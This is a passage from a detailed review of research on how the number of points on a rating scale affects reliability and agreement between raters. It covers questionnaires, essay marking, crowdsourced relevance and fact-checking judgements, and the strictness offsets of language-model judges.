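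That best number was 7, 5 or 4, depending on how fast the noise grew. The true values had a standard deviation of 1. In the mildest case, the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.05 with two options to 0.5 with twenty, and in the most severe case it rose from 0.2 to 2. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that other growth rates would have given a different best number. They consider it unreasonable to assume that noise stays constant, but their simulation had no human respondents, so it cannot show whether it does.

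Respondents can also avoid the difficulty by ignoring most of the options. Sun and colleagues mention people who use only multiples of 10 on a 100-point scale, which reduces the 101 grades to 11 and brings back the rounding error.

### Where the number seven came from

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, credit Percival Symonds with being the first to recommend seven grades, in 1924. Symonds was concerned with agreement between raters and asked how coarse a scale could be before it lost too much reliability. Pemberton, in *A Technique For Determining the Optimum Rating Scale of Opinion Measures*, quotes his limit as a drop in reliability from 0.91 to 0.90, or an equally harmful drop from a lower starting point, such as from 0.535 to 0.50. Symonds called this limit arbitrary. Applying it to the rounding formula gives eight grades for the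 noisier graders and eighteen for the precise ones. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual, objected that Symonds had not proved the case for seven experimentally.

Pemberton borrowed the limit to choose a scale for an opinion survey. At the University of Southern California, 450 students rated twenty proposals for legislation twice, two days apart. A quarter of each class used each of four scales. The correlation between first and second answers was 0.75 on five points, 0.82 on seven, 0.79 on nine and 0.80 on eleven. Pemberton chose seven but warned that other tests might need a different scale. The lower correlation at five points is fairly clear, but the advantage of seven over nine and eleven is only 0.02 or 0.03, and different students used each scale.

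The best-known support for seven points comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), a review of experiments on how many levels of a simple stimulus people can identify. In one experiment, listeners heard one tone at a time and identified it by number. They rarely made mistakes with four tones but often did with five or more. Miller measured performance in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely alternatives and two bits between four. However many tones there were, the listeners' answers carried at most 2.5 bits, enough to sort tones into about six classes without error. The limit was about five classes for loudness and four for saltiness. Across all the stimuli, the limits ranged from 3 to 15 classes and averaged about 6.5.

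Miller remarked that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales by intuition, and he thought the results for pitch supported that choice. The limit is on what people can distinguish, and in one experiment he describes, it didn't depend on how many answers they could choose from. Hake and Garner asked people to judge the position of a pointer between two marks, either with any number from 0 to 100 or with only the positions actually used. In both versions, the answers carried about 3.25 bits of information about the pointer's position. The extra numbers didn't help people judge more finely, but they didn't confuse them either, which is evidence against the idea that long scales always add noise.

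Raters who can distinguish only about six levels may still do better with more than six grades. For normally distributed impressions, information theory gives the number of levels a rater can tell apart as roughly √(1 + I/N). This is about two for the noisier graders in the table and five for the precise ones. Yet the noisier graders did better with five grades than with three, and the precise ones did better with ten than with five. Raters often confuse neighbouring grades on these longer scales, but a grade that is off by one still gives some information about the answer.

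The stimuli in most of these experiments varied in only one respect. The position of a dot in a square varies in two, and people could identify about 24 positions. A written answer varies in many more. Eli Cox, who reviewed the research on scale length in 1980, also questioned applying Miller's limit to rating scales. According to *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Responses* (Viswanathan and Sudman, 1992), he objected that the experiments tested perception, not memory. Miller himself ends his paper by listing the seven-point scale alongside the seven seas and the seven deadly sins, and suspects that the repeated seven is "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

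Other researchers favored much longer scales. Champney and Marshall reported in 1939 that reliability rose markedly as scales grew to 12 options, rose a little more up to 30, and then declined slightly. Garner, who had run the loudness experiment, tested scales with 4 to 20 options and concluded in 1960 that no single number was best but that more options generally improved precision.

Cox's review tried to reconcile these positions by treating scale length as a trade-off between signal and noise. More options let a scale carry more information, but only if respondents can use them properly; otherwise the extra variation is error. As van Bebber and colleagues summarise it, Cox held that no number suits all circumstances, that two or three options are too few, and that more than nine aren't worthwhile. This advice is sensible but leaves open how much noise people add when they have more options.

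### Experiments with questionnaires

Preston and Colman tested this directly by asking 149 respondents, mostly students at the University of Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service, such as promptness and cleanliness, on eleven scales in random order. Ten of the scales had between 2 and 11 points, and respondents circled a number. For the eleventh, they wrote a number from 0 to 100. Of the 149 respondents, 129 repeated the whole questionnaire one to three weeks later.

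| Points | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with retest | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The shortest scales were the least repeatable, as expected from rounding error. Rounding error cannot explain why repeatability also fell from 0.94 on the nine-point scale to 0.90 on the 101-point scale. If that drop is real, noise must have grown by about 70% relative to the true differences between respondents. This is the experiment's best evidence that long scales add noise, but it is not strong. The 101-point scale was significantly less repeatable than only the eight- and nine-point scales. It also differed from the others in format, because respondents wrote down a number with no scale in view instead of circling one, which may be harder to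 repeat. Alpha did not drop, and none of its differences between scales were significant.

The respondents also rated the scales themselves. They found the 101-point scale the slowest and hardest to use, but the best for expressing their feelings (79 out of 100, compared with 18 for the two-point scale). Overall, they liked the ten-point scale best, followed closely by the seven-point and nine-point scales.

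In *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019), Simms, Zelazny and colleagues randomly assigned 1,358 undergraduates to groups so that nobody had to answer on all eleven scales. Five groups each answered a 44-item personality questionnaire on two neighbouring scale lengths, from two and three points in the first group to ten and eleven in the last. A sixth group used a slider twice. Measurement was less precise with two to five options than with six, and neither more options nor the slider improved it further. In *Strongly agree* (2019), a University at Buffalo press release about the study, Simms explains the result by saying that a precise scale "does not mean people can make precise estimates". This fits the lack of improvement beyond six options, because once rater noise is much larger than rounding error, reducing rounding error further barely improves precision. It doesn't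 require noise to grow with the number of options. The scores' correlations with outside criteria did not follow the same pattern, so it is less clear that the short scales were worse for prediction.

Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, made a similar and often cited recommendation of four to seven options. Their evidence came from a simulation with 30 items, two to nine options and samples of 50 to 500 respondents. Reliability fell off with fewer than four options and barely rose with more than seven. As in the simulation by Cicchetti and colleagues, the simulated respondents could not get confused by a long scale, so it is not surprising that reliability levelled off instead of falling.

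### Ten formats and 3,434 pupils

*How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026) is the most detailed recent study. It combines a simulation with an experiment on Taiwanese pupils and uses the same statistical model for both. The model can be applied directly to marks on a continuous line, whereas many earlier methods need a limited number of categories.

The simulation generated continuous responses and then grouped them into 3 to 20 equal bands. The tests had 11, 21, 41 or 61 items. With 11 items and 200 respondents, reliability was 0.810 on three points, 0.840 on five, 0.848 on seven, 0.851 on nine and 0.856 for the continuous responses. With 61 items, it rose only from 0.967 on three points to 0.977 for the continuous responses. Every scale length used the same underlying responses, so the differences between scale lengths came only from rounding.

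In the experiment, 3,434 pupils with an average age of 13.7 said how much they liked various activities in a computerised test of career interests. The test covered six types of interest with ten items each. Pupils answered by moving an icon along a scale that had 5, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 20 or 101 points or was a continuous line. The first of eight groups used the 5-, 7- and 9-point scales, the second used 9 and 10 points, the third 10 and 11, and so on up to the last, which used 101 points and the line. Neighbouring groups therefore shared a format, which let the researchers link the results.

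Here are the reliabilities for the least and the most reliably measured of the six interests:

| Interest | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 to 20 | 101 | Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.626 | 0.729 | 0.765 | 0.763–0.800 | 0.835 | 0.841 |
| Conventional | 0.803 | 0.853 | 0.870 | 0.841–0.867 | 0.887 | 0.902 |

Reliability rose steeply at first and then more slowly. Yang and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the average reliabilities for scales of 5 to 20 points and estimated that the slope changed at 7.6 points, with a standard error of 0.3. Estimates for the separate interests ranged from 7.4 to 7.8. Between 9 and 20 points, reliability sometimes fell as the number of points increased. For all six interests, reliability was highest on the line scale and second highest on the 101-point scale.

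This is good evidence against the claim that people always do worse on very fine scales, but weaker evidence for a turning point at 7.6. The study had no six- or eight-point scale, so 7.6 is an interpolation, and the steep part of the curve is based on the 371 pupils in the first group. The researchers also assigned formats by classroom instead of by pupil. If the classes that used the finest scales happened to have more varied interests, their reliability would have been higher on any scale. Neighbouring groups did not differ significantly in the spread of their answers on the formats they shared, but small differences could still add up over eight groups.

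The gains are also too large for rounding to explain. Reliability for realistic interests rose by 0.139 from five points to nine, compared with 0.011 in the simulation with 11 items. Differences between classes cannot explain this, because the same pupils used both scales. The pupils may have answered differently on the longer scale, or practice with the items may have made their answers more consistent. The statistical model, built for continuous answers, may also handle coarse ones less well. Whatever the cause, another test could easily show a smaller gain.

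### Why the studies disagree

Most of these studies found that scales with only two or three options are less reliable, and that the gains from adding options slow somewhere between five and ten. Their results differ beyond that, partly because they measured different things. Preston and Colman's retest correlations suggest a decline at 101 points, but their alphas suggest a plateau. The two measures can differ because a respondent can answer five questions consistently in one sitting and still answer them differently the next week.

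Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues (2023), in *Brief Report*, gave a personality questionnaire with different numbers of options to two samples, of 893 and 1,213 people. Cronbach's alpha was generally lower with fewer options, but the difference disappeared when they used ordinal alpha. Ordinal alpha is meant to undo the rounding by estimating how consistent the answers would be on the continuous scale that the categories are supposed to divide up. The result suggests that the respondents' underlying judgements were about equally consistent on all the scales, which supports the rounding model. The loss from a short scale still matters to anyone who uses the raw scores.

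The number of items matters because rounding error, like noise, averages out over many answers. In the earlier example with noise of 12, a single grade has a reliability of 0.69 on five points and 0.74 without rounding. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a total of ten such grades a reliability of 0.958 on five points and 0.965 without rounding. A study with a long questionnaire is therefore likely to find that scale length hardly matters, while a study with a few items may find a clear benefit from more points.

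Cutting continuous answers into categories before analysing them can't be the main reason some studies found no advantage for sliders, unless the categories were few and wide. Yang and colleagues put much of the blame on this practice, noting that Simms and colleagues divided their slider into equal segments and that another team cut a line for rating pain into 51. Cutting a line in two loses a lot of information, but 51 segments would add a rounding variance of only 0.3 in the example above, where even the precise graders have a noise variance of 16.

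### From questionnaires to graders

All of these experiments asked people about themselves or their own experiences, so the results apply only partly to graders. Cox distinguished between scales that measure respondents and scales that measure stimuli. A personality questionnaire measures respondents, usually by combining many items, which averages out some of the rounding error. A grade for a chatbot's answer, which measures a stimulus, is often a single number, so it keeps its full rounding error. The number of points could therefore matter more for graders than the questionnaire studies suggest.

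However, a questionnaire's reliability can come partly from habits that would make two graders disagree when scoring the same answer. Some people, for example, choose extreme answers whatever the question. If one pupil drags every icon to the far end of the line and another stays near the middle, each looks consistent across ten items, and the difference between them can be mistaken for a difference in interests. According to van Bebber and colleagues, the psychologist Lee Cronbach warned that adding options to raise reliability may encourage such habits and make the scores less valid.

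People can also make finer distinctions than they care about, so high reliability on a long scale doesn't show that the extra distinctions are useful. Viswanathan and Sudman give the example of shoppers who think of breakfast cereals as simply high or low in calories. They might still rate cereals consistently on five points, but the difference between a 4 and a 5 wouldn't matter when they chose what to buy. Similarly, a grader could reliably score a tobacco plan with one moralizing sentence above a plan with two, even if the developer only wanted to know whether the model had moralized.

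People also differ in how they use a scale's options. In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, Kutscher and Eid (2024) had 7,042 online workers answer eight questions about well-being on a randomly assigned scale with 4, 6 or 11 points, and then again on whichever of the three they preferred. On the scale they chose, 55–58% used the categories in the ordinary way, an increase of 12–15% over the assigned scales. Others favoured certain parts of the scale or skipped categories they didn't need. Graders given the same scale may therefore still use it with different granularity, though letting each choose a scale would make their grades hard to compare. On a scale from 0 to 10, one grader might use every number while another uses only 0, 5 and 10, and they would often disagree even if their impressions of the answers were identical.

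## Several people rating the same work on coarser and finer scales

Testing whether raters agree more on a longer scale requires several people to rate the same items while only the number of points changes. Studies in essay marking, psychiatry, web search, fact-checking and language technology come close, but changing the scale usually changes other things too. For example, replacing four named categories with a slider from 0 to 100 also removes the names, and raters drag a pointer instead of ticking a box.

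### Pluses and minuses on essay grades

Essay markers can use more grades without learning a new scale. *Using rating augmentation to expand the scale of an analytic rubric* (Penny, 2000) describes a study of 120 pieces from Georgia's 11th-grade writing test. Markers scored four aspects of the writing on four-point scales, with benchmark papers for each grade. If a paper seemed slightly better or worse than the benchmarks for its grade, the marker added a plus or a minus. This turned four grades into twelve but kept the same labels and benchmarks.

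Most measures of reliability between markers tended to improve. Exact agreement fell, as did adjacent agreement, in which scores one step apart also count as a match. Both results are what the earlier model of normally distributed impressions predicts. If two markers' impressions correlate at 0.8 and the grades are evenly spaced, it gives these approximate values:

| Grades | Exact agreement | Within one step | Weighted kappa, quadratic |
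|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | nearly 100% | 0.67 |
| 12 | 30% | 75% | 0.78 |

One step on the twelve-grade scale is a third of a full grade, so the lower agreement figures don't mean the markers were further apart.

The rise in reliability is more informative, because weighted kappa in this model would have dropped from 0.67 to 0.59 if the markers had added pluses and minuses at random. Most of the reliability measures rose instead, so the markers must have agreed to some extent about which papers were better or worse than their grade suggested. Penny also found some evidence that the longer scale could make scores for separate aspects of writing reliable enough to use in feedback to teachers.

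### Relevance of search results

Researchers who test search engines often pay crowd workers (people recruited online for small tasks) to judge which documents are relevant to a query. *On the effect of relevance scales in crowdsourcing relevance assessments* (Roitero, Maddalena and Mizzaro, 2021) compared judgements made on scales with 2, 4 and 100 levels and on an open-ended scale.

*How Many Crowd Workers Do I Need?* (Roitero, La Barbera and colleagues, 2023) describes the unusually well-controlled experiment that produced the data for the first three scales. It covered 4,269 documents on 18 topics, with ten workers per document. Workers on every scale received the same documents in the same batches and order, but the labels differed. The two-level scale offered "not relevant" and "relevant", the four-level scale added "marginally relevant" and "highly relevant", and the finest scale used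 numbers. A worker who thought a document marginally relevant could therefore choose that label on the four-level scale, but on the two-level scale had to decide whether it counted as "relevant".

The crowd agreed with experts about equally well on all the scales, but workers agreed more with each other on the finer ones. As with quadratically weighted kappa, agreement between workers could rise because finer scales round their judgments less, even if they judged no more carefully.

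The 2023 paper also calculates how many workers a researcher needs to tell two documents apart, based on how much workers' scores for the same document vary. This number hardly depended on the scale. The choice of dataset, which includes the choice of scale, explained about 4% of the variation in the number needed, compared with 26% for the topic and 27% for whether experts considered the document relevant. So although agreement was higher on finer scales, they didn't clearly reduce the number of workers needed.

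Finer scales did lead to higher correlations when the researchers used the judgements to rank search systems. Such a ranking averages over many documents, so finer grades can improve it even when individual judgements remain noisy.

*Studying Topical Relevance, with Evidence-based Crowdsourcing* (Inel, Haralabopoulos and colleagues, 2018) found that workers were more accurate with two levels of relevance than with three. This may not mean that shorter scales are better, because accuracy, like exact agreement, tends to be higher when there are fewer categories to confuse.

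Magnitude estimation uses an open-ended scale, on which a rater gives each item a number in proportion to how strong the quality being rated seems. *On Crowdsourcing Relevance Magnitudes for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, by Maddalena, Mizzaro and colleagues, reports over 50,000 such scores, which on average put documents in the same order as ordinary relevance grades. But one worker's 50 may mean the same as another's 5, so researchers have to convert the scores to a common scale before comparing them. The measured agreement then depends on the conversion method as well as on the raters.

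The common recommendation of about seven points also appears in this field, but here it is based on raters' confidence. Tang, Shaw and Vevea (1999), in *Towards the identification of the optimal number of relevance categories*, asked people to judge bibliographic records on scales with 2 to 11 points and say how confident they were. Confidence peaked at about seven points in the main study. In the pilot it rose up to eleven points, but only slightly after six. Two people can be confident in different grades, so these results don't show how the number of points affects agreement between raters.

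### Truth of political statements

Crowd workers agreed much less when judging whether politicians had told the truth. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) used 180 statements by American and Australian politicians that professional fact-checkers had already graded. About 600 American workers searched for evidence and judged the statements, each using one of three scales. The first had three levels (negative, in-between and positive), the second had six, from "lie" to "true", and the third was a slider from 0 to 100. Ten workers judged each statement on each scale.

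Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.066 and 0.131 on all three scales, for both countries' statements. The researchers then converted the finer scores to the coarser scales, using many different cut points, and alpha stayed between 0 and 0.15. So the low agreement was not caused by having too many grades.

The researchers concluded that the scale doesn't affect the quality of the judgements. But their raters were so noisy that rounding could hardly have made a visible difference. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one worker and suppose that it would be 0.10 without rounding, the rounding model from the previous section predicts about 0.07 on three evenly spaced grades and still 0.10 on 101. That difference is smaller than the difference between the lowest and highest alphas in the experiment.

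The average scores on different scales correlated at only about 0.55 to 0.6 for American statements and 0.35 to 0.5 for Australian ones. Ordinary disagreement between workers is enough to explain most of this mismatch, though Roitero and Soprano's team took it as a sign that people judge the same statement differently on different scales. By the Spearman-Brown formula, single-worker reliabilities of 0.066 and 0.131 give reliabilities of 0.41 and 0.60 for panels of ten workers, and two such panels should correlate at about the same level even if they used the same scale.

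Workers showed some signs of finding the slider harder. On it, 22% failed the quality checks, compared with 12% on three levels and 14% on six. The main check was to score an obviously false statement lower than an obviously true one. Someone answering at random would pass it a third of the time on three levels and about half the time on the slider, where ties are rare. Because the check was easier to pass by chance on the slider, the higher failure rate there is probably a real sign of confusion or carelessness. The researchers discarded workers who failed, so they removed a larger share of the slider group, which could have made agreement among the rest look better.

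Workers also often used the slider as if it were a coarser scale, with 35% of their scores at multiples of 10 and 23% at exactly 0, 50 or 100.

After the fact-checkers' six grades were merged into two, the crowd's average scores for true and false statements differed significantly on every scale, whereas the scores for neighbouring grades had not. Part of this improvement came from the larger groups, since each of the six grades had 20 American statements and each of the two merged grades had 60. The thesis *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes a later task in which workers used five levels, and their judgements followed those of experts about as well as in the earlier experiment. The later task also differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of using five levels.

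### A line instead of categories

Remington, Tyrer and colleagues (1979), in *Comparative reliability of categorical and analogue rating scales*, tested agreement on 26 items from the Present State Examination, a standard interview about psychiatric symptoms. They compared the usual categories (absent, mild to moderate, and severe) with separate analogue scales, which use a continuous line. In one part of the study the assessors rated audiotapes, and in the other they interviewed the patient independently on the same day. Agreement was higher for the tapes, presumably because both assessors had heard the same answers.

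The format made no significant difference to agreement. Remington and colleagues then grouped the analogue ratings into two, three and four categories and again found no significant effect, although reliability did appear to depend on the choice of statistic. They concluded that reliability should not influence how many points a psychiatric scale has. But the two-category ratings were rounded from marks on a line, so they don't show how assessors would rate if they could choose only "absent" or "present". Assessors might interpret a mild symptom differently if they knew it had to count as one or the other.

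Two of the researchers, Tyrer and Cicchetti, later worked on the simulation that favoured seven points. In the simulation paper, Cicchetti and colleagues describe the 1979 result as probably specific to its sample. That is possible, but unlike the simulation, the 1979 study used real assessors, whose agreement could change with the scale.

*Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP* (Belz and Kow, 2011) compared a scale of seven labelled categories with an unmarked line that recorded scores from 0 to 100. University staff rated weather forecasts and students rated image descriptions, and most of these texts were computer-generated. In each experiment, different people used each scale, but one group repeated the whole task, which shows how much agreement varies when the scale stays the same.

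Agreement was measured with Kendall's W, which compares the order in which raters place items and ranges from 0 to 1. It does not reflect differences in how strict the raters are. It also tends to be higher in small panels, so the figures for the 22 staff and the 8 students are not comparable with each other.

| Texts and criterion | Seven points | Seven points, repeated | Line | Line, repeated |
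|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, clarity | 0.497 | 0.453 | 0.485 | – |
| Forecasts, readability | 0.533 | 0.488 | 0.480 | – |
| Images, adequacy | 0.598 | – | 0.471 | 0.595 |
| Images, fluency | 0.640 | – | 0.676 | 0.729 |

For adequacy, agreement was 0.127 lower on the line than on the seven-point scale, but it rose by 0.124 when the same people used the line again. Anyone who saw only the first run would have concluded the line was worse. The other differences between formats were at most 0.053, about the same as the differences between repeats.

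W probably measures agreement about systems here rather than about single texts. In the image experiment, eight systems or groups of people each described 112 sets of images, which made 896 descriptions, and the eight students gave 112 ratings each. If the ratings covered all the descriptions, no two students in a run rated the same description. Their scores could still show whether they ranked the eight sources in a similar order. Two graders can agree about which model complies best overall and still disagree about many of its answers.

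Other measures don't consistently favour either format. Ratings on the line showed one to three more significant differences between systems in three comparisons, and one fewer in the fourth. Differences between raters affected scores on the line more than seven-point scores for forecasts, but less for the fluency of image descriptions. For adequacy, the systems' average scores on seven points correlated at 0.957 with those from the first run on the line, while the two runs on the line correlated at 0.874 with each other. Belz and Kow recommend the line partly because their raters strongly preferred it, and because they consider its scores better suited to common statistical tests. Their data support the claim that the line is about as good as seven points, but not that it makes raters agree more.

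### Pass marks and adjustments to the scores

A difference between two scales can also come from the rule for counting an answer as positive. In *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development*, Remus, Smith and Wuytack (2021) surveyed clinicians, researchers, patients and policymakers about which outcomes medical trials should measure for pelvic girdle pain. They randomly assigned 205 people to a five-point or nine-point scale of importance. An outcome reached "consensus" when at least 70% of people in three of the five groups, including the patients, rated it as important. In the first round, 41 of 53 outcomes reached consensus on the five-point scale and 29 on the nine-point scale.

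This doesn't show that people agree more on five points, because the two scales had different thresholds for counting a rating as "important". The threshold was 4 on the five-point scale and 7 on the nine-point scale. If people divide the same range of importance into equal bands, a 4 starts 60% of the way up and a 7 starts 67% of the way up, so the five-point scale had the lower threshold. Someone who considered an outcome slightly more important than "unsure", the midpoint, could choose 6 on the nine-point scale without the rating counting as "important", but the next grade above the midpoint on the five-point scale was 4, which met the threshold.

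The survey's definition of consensus also measures approval more than agreement. If everyone had rated an outcome as unimportant, they would have agreed perfectly, but the outcome would not have reached consensus. Remus and colleagues cite another survey in which almost twice as many outcomes reached consensus on a nine-point scale as on a three-point scale. Two such surveys can easily differ on which scale produces more consensus if they set different thresholds for it.

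Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had crowd workers use continuous scales and tested two ways of controlling quality without comparing the workers with experts. In a later paper, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues report that with their method, significant differences between translation systems appear much more often. This result can't be attributed to the scale alone, because the method also includes checks on the raters, and removing careless workers would help on a five-point scale too.

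A researcher can also standardise the scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores, which removes differences in strictness. For the two graders in the first section, one of whom was always a grade stricter, this would raise the absolute-agreement ICC from 0.72 to 1.00 without changing the number of grades. Comparing standardised scores from 0 to 100 with raw grades from 1 to 5 therefore gives the longer scale an advantage unrelated to its length.

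Comparing existing datasets with different scales is even less informative. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) brought together 20 datasets of human judgements of language. GPT-4o had an average kappa of 0.28 with people on categorical labels and an average rank correlation of 0.50 with them on graded ratings. These two figures are not comparable because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, and because most of the items were different.

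Persona Chat, a collection of chatbot conversations, had both categorical and graded judgements. Individual people matched the pooled human judgements more closely on the categorical questions (a kappa of 0.88) than on the graded ones (a rank correlation of 0.61). But the two sets of questions were about different properties of the conversations, and some properties are easier to agree on than others. A comparison of scale lengths has to keep the question the same.

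### How large an effect could be

None of these experiments shows that reliability between raters falls sharply on a scale with about 100 points. Penny's markers and the workers who judged relevance agreed more on finer scales by at least some measures, while the studies of psychiatric symptoms, political statements and generated text found no consistent difference.

Those null results don't rule out a modest benefit. In the earlier model, going from seven grades to a hundred raised quadratically weighted kappa by only 0.05. In Belz and Kow's experiment, agreement changed by 0.04 to 0.12 when the same people simply repeated the task, so a gain of that size would have been very hard to detect. A more sensitive experiment would have many people grade the same large set of items on both scales, in random order and some time apart.

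There is especially little evidence on graders who have only two options. Remington and colleagues created their two categories after the ratings were made, and the coarsest scale in the political study had three points. The relevance studies gave workers a two-level scale, but "relevant" is a looser standard than a written rule, and most crowd workers have little training in applying one. Essay markers with benchmark papers are closer to people grading long AI answers against a specification. Penny's result suggests that such markers can use more than four grades, but the coarsest scale in that study had four, so it offers no direct comparison with pass/fail.

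## Disagreement that comes from strictness, anchors and unclear criteria

Some disagreement between graders has a lasting cause, so it recurs when the same people grade again. One grader may be stricter than another, take "mostly compliant" to mean something different, or have a different idea of what the rule forbids. Adding points to the scale reduces rounding error, but it does little to resolve these differences and can make some of them worse.

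### Strictness and use of the range

Suppose two graders have the same impressions of a batch of answers, except that one grader's are always 10 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. If the impressions cover the scale evenly, the share of answers that get different grades depends on the scale:

| Scale | Answers with different grades | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | all | 10 points |
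| Five grades, each 20 points wide | half | one grade |
| Pass/fail, pass mark at 50 | a tenth | pass against fail |

On the 0–100 scale, the two raters' scores correlate perfectly, although none of them match. Most of this offset doesn't show on the pass/fail scale, but the raters still disagree on answers just above the pass mark, and the stricter rater is always the one who fails them.

An analyst can centre the scores by subtracting each grader's average from that grader's scores. This removes the offset completely on the 0–100 scale, where every pair of scores differs by exactly 10. On five grades, the average difference is half a grade but each pair differs by zero or one, so centring leaves every pair half a grade apart. With pass/fail labels, an analyst can correct the overall pass rate but can't tell which of the strict grader's failures should have passed. A finer scale therefore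 preserves the information needed to correct for strictness, though it doesn't make graders equally strict.

Correcting for a difference in strictness can raise agreement more than adding grades does. Suppose two graders have the noise of the noisier graders in the rounding example, a standard deviation of 12, and one is 10 points stricter than the other. On five grades, their absolute-agreement ICC is about 0.64. Moving to 101 grades raises it to 0.67, while keeping five grades and removing the offset raises it to 0.69.

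Centring assumes that the graders' batches are equally good. If one grader simply received worse answers, centring erases a real difference. The many-facet Rasch model, which extends a model of test answers by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, avoids this by estimating strictness and quality together:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = item's level − grader's strictness − difficulty of step k

P(k) is the probability of grade k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the grade below it. If an average grader is 2.7 times as likely to give an answer a 5 as a 4, the natural logarithm of P(5)/P(4) is about 1. A grader who is one unit stricter is equally likely to give either grade. Software estimates all the terms at once, so graders can have different batches as long as some shared answers link them. But every extra grade adds a step to estimate. A 0–100 scale has 100 steps, and many of its scores are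 too rare for those steps to be estimated well, so an analyst would usually have to merge scores first.

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) warn in *BenGER*, a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, that a language-model judge's scores can correlate highly with people's scores and still differ from them by a constant amount. They had six models grade the same case solutions, written by twelve AI systems, on a 100-point scale with a pass mark of 50. They then corrected each judge's scores by subtracting its average difference from human reviewers, and recalculated the pass rates.

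| Judge | Rank correlation with main judge | Pass rate | Pass rate without offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini (main judge) | – | 62% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.97 | 58% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.95 | 71% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 59% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.92 | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.92 | 88% | 58% |

All the judges ranked the twelve systems in nearly the same order, but Qwen passed 88% of the solutions and Opus only 58%. Subtracting one number from all of a judge's scores, to remove its offset from the main judge, worked well for Qwen but badly for Gemini, which went from passing too many solutions to passing too few. The systems' average scores suggest that Qwen's offset was nearly constant and Gemini's was not. Qwen scored the weakest system 14 points higher than the main judge did, and GPT-5.4, one of the strongest systems, 16 points higher. Gemini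 gave the weakest system the same score as the main judge but scored GPT-5.4 17 points higher. Because Gemini spread its scores over more of the scale, the subtraction pushed the weaker solutions too low. The standardising described earlier would correct more of this, because it also divides by the spread of each judge's scores.

Strictness can also depend on who wrote the text. Sonnet scored human-written solutions 0.6 points higher than the human reviewers did, but AI-written ones 6.9 points higher. These figures come from only 30 and 15 solutions, but they suggest that an offset measured on one kind of text may not apply to another. Correcting for strictness also doesn't remove all disagreement. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no average offset on the human-written solutions, yet its score for a typical solution was 10.8 points away from the reviewers' average.

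### Written descriptions of the grades

A verbal anchor is a written description of a grade. Some scales have an anchor for every grade, and others have them only at the two ends, such as a 0–100 scale that runs from "flagrant violation" to "full compliance". Graders using the second kind have to decide for themselves what a 60 means, and they may settle on different standards.

For the tobacco plan, a developer could describe five grades fairly easily. A 5 has no moral remarks, a 4 has one in passing, and a 3 has several. A 2 opens with moral questions before giving the plan, and a 1 withholds the plan until the founder answers them. With ten grades, the developer would have to distinguish a passing remark from a slightly more insistent one. Words like "minor" and "moderate" don't solve this, because graders can disagree about what they mean. An answer can also fit parts of two descriptions,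 as when a plan opens with a single moral question, and adding more descriptions makes this more likely.

Rubric writers can describe bands of scores instead. The *BenGER* rubric has three descriptions for each of its ten criteria, however many points the criterion is worth. Correctness of the result is worth 20 points, and its bands are roughly 0–8, 10–14 and 18–20, so a grader who wants to give 16 has no description to check it against. Formal care is worth only 2 points, so every whole-point score has its own description.

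Yet the main judge agreed with people most on criteria such as the correctness of the result, and least on formal care and terminology. This is weak evidence against describing every grade, because some criteria are easier to judge than others and scores on a two-point criterion have little variation to correlate. Even with these descriptions, the highest and lowest of three human reviewers' scores for a solution were 24 points apart on average.

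Some scales name their grades without describing them. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded answers from a mock Thai bar examination from 0 to 10, in half points. Under the official regulation, an answer with the correct conclusion gets 0–1 if its reasoning is unusable, 2–5 if it has some acceptable reasoning, 5–6 if the reasoning is acceptable, 7–8 if it is good and 9–10 if it is very good. The regulation gives no criteria for telling these levels apart, so examiners rely on their training.

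One of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, used only two of the 21 possible scores, 3.5 and 7.5, for the answers that the examiners also graded. Akarajaradwong and colleagues interpret this as a collapse into pass and fail. But the two scores are also the midpoints of the 2–5 and 7–8 ranges, so the model may have picked a named level and then the middle of its range.

Even a two-point scale can have confusing labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested judges on a criterion that an answer meets only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. In one made-up case, Haiku correctly explained that the answer failed because it asked follow-up questions, but then marked the criterion as met.

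### When more than one grade is defensible

A careful grader may think that the tobacco plan with one stray sentence could reasonably pass or fail, because the rule doesn't settle whether such a small remark counts. For such cases, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes forced choice, where raters must pick one grade, from a response set, where they mark every grade they consider reasonable.

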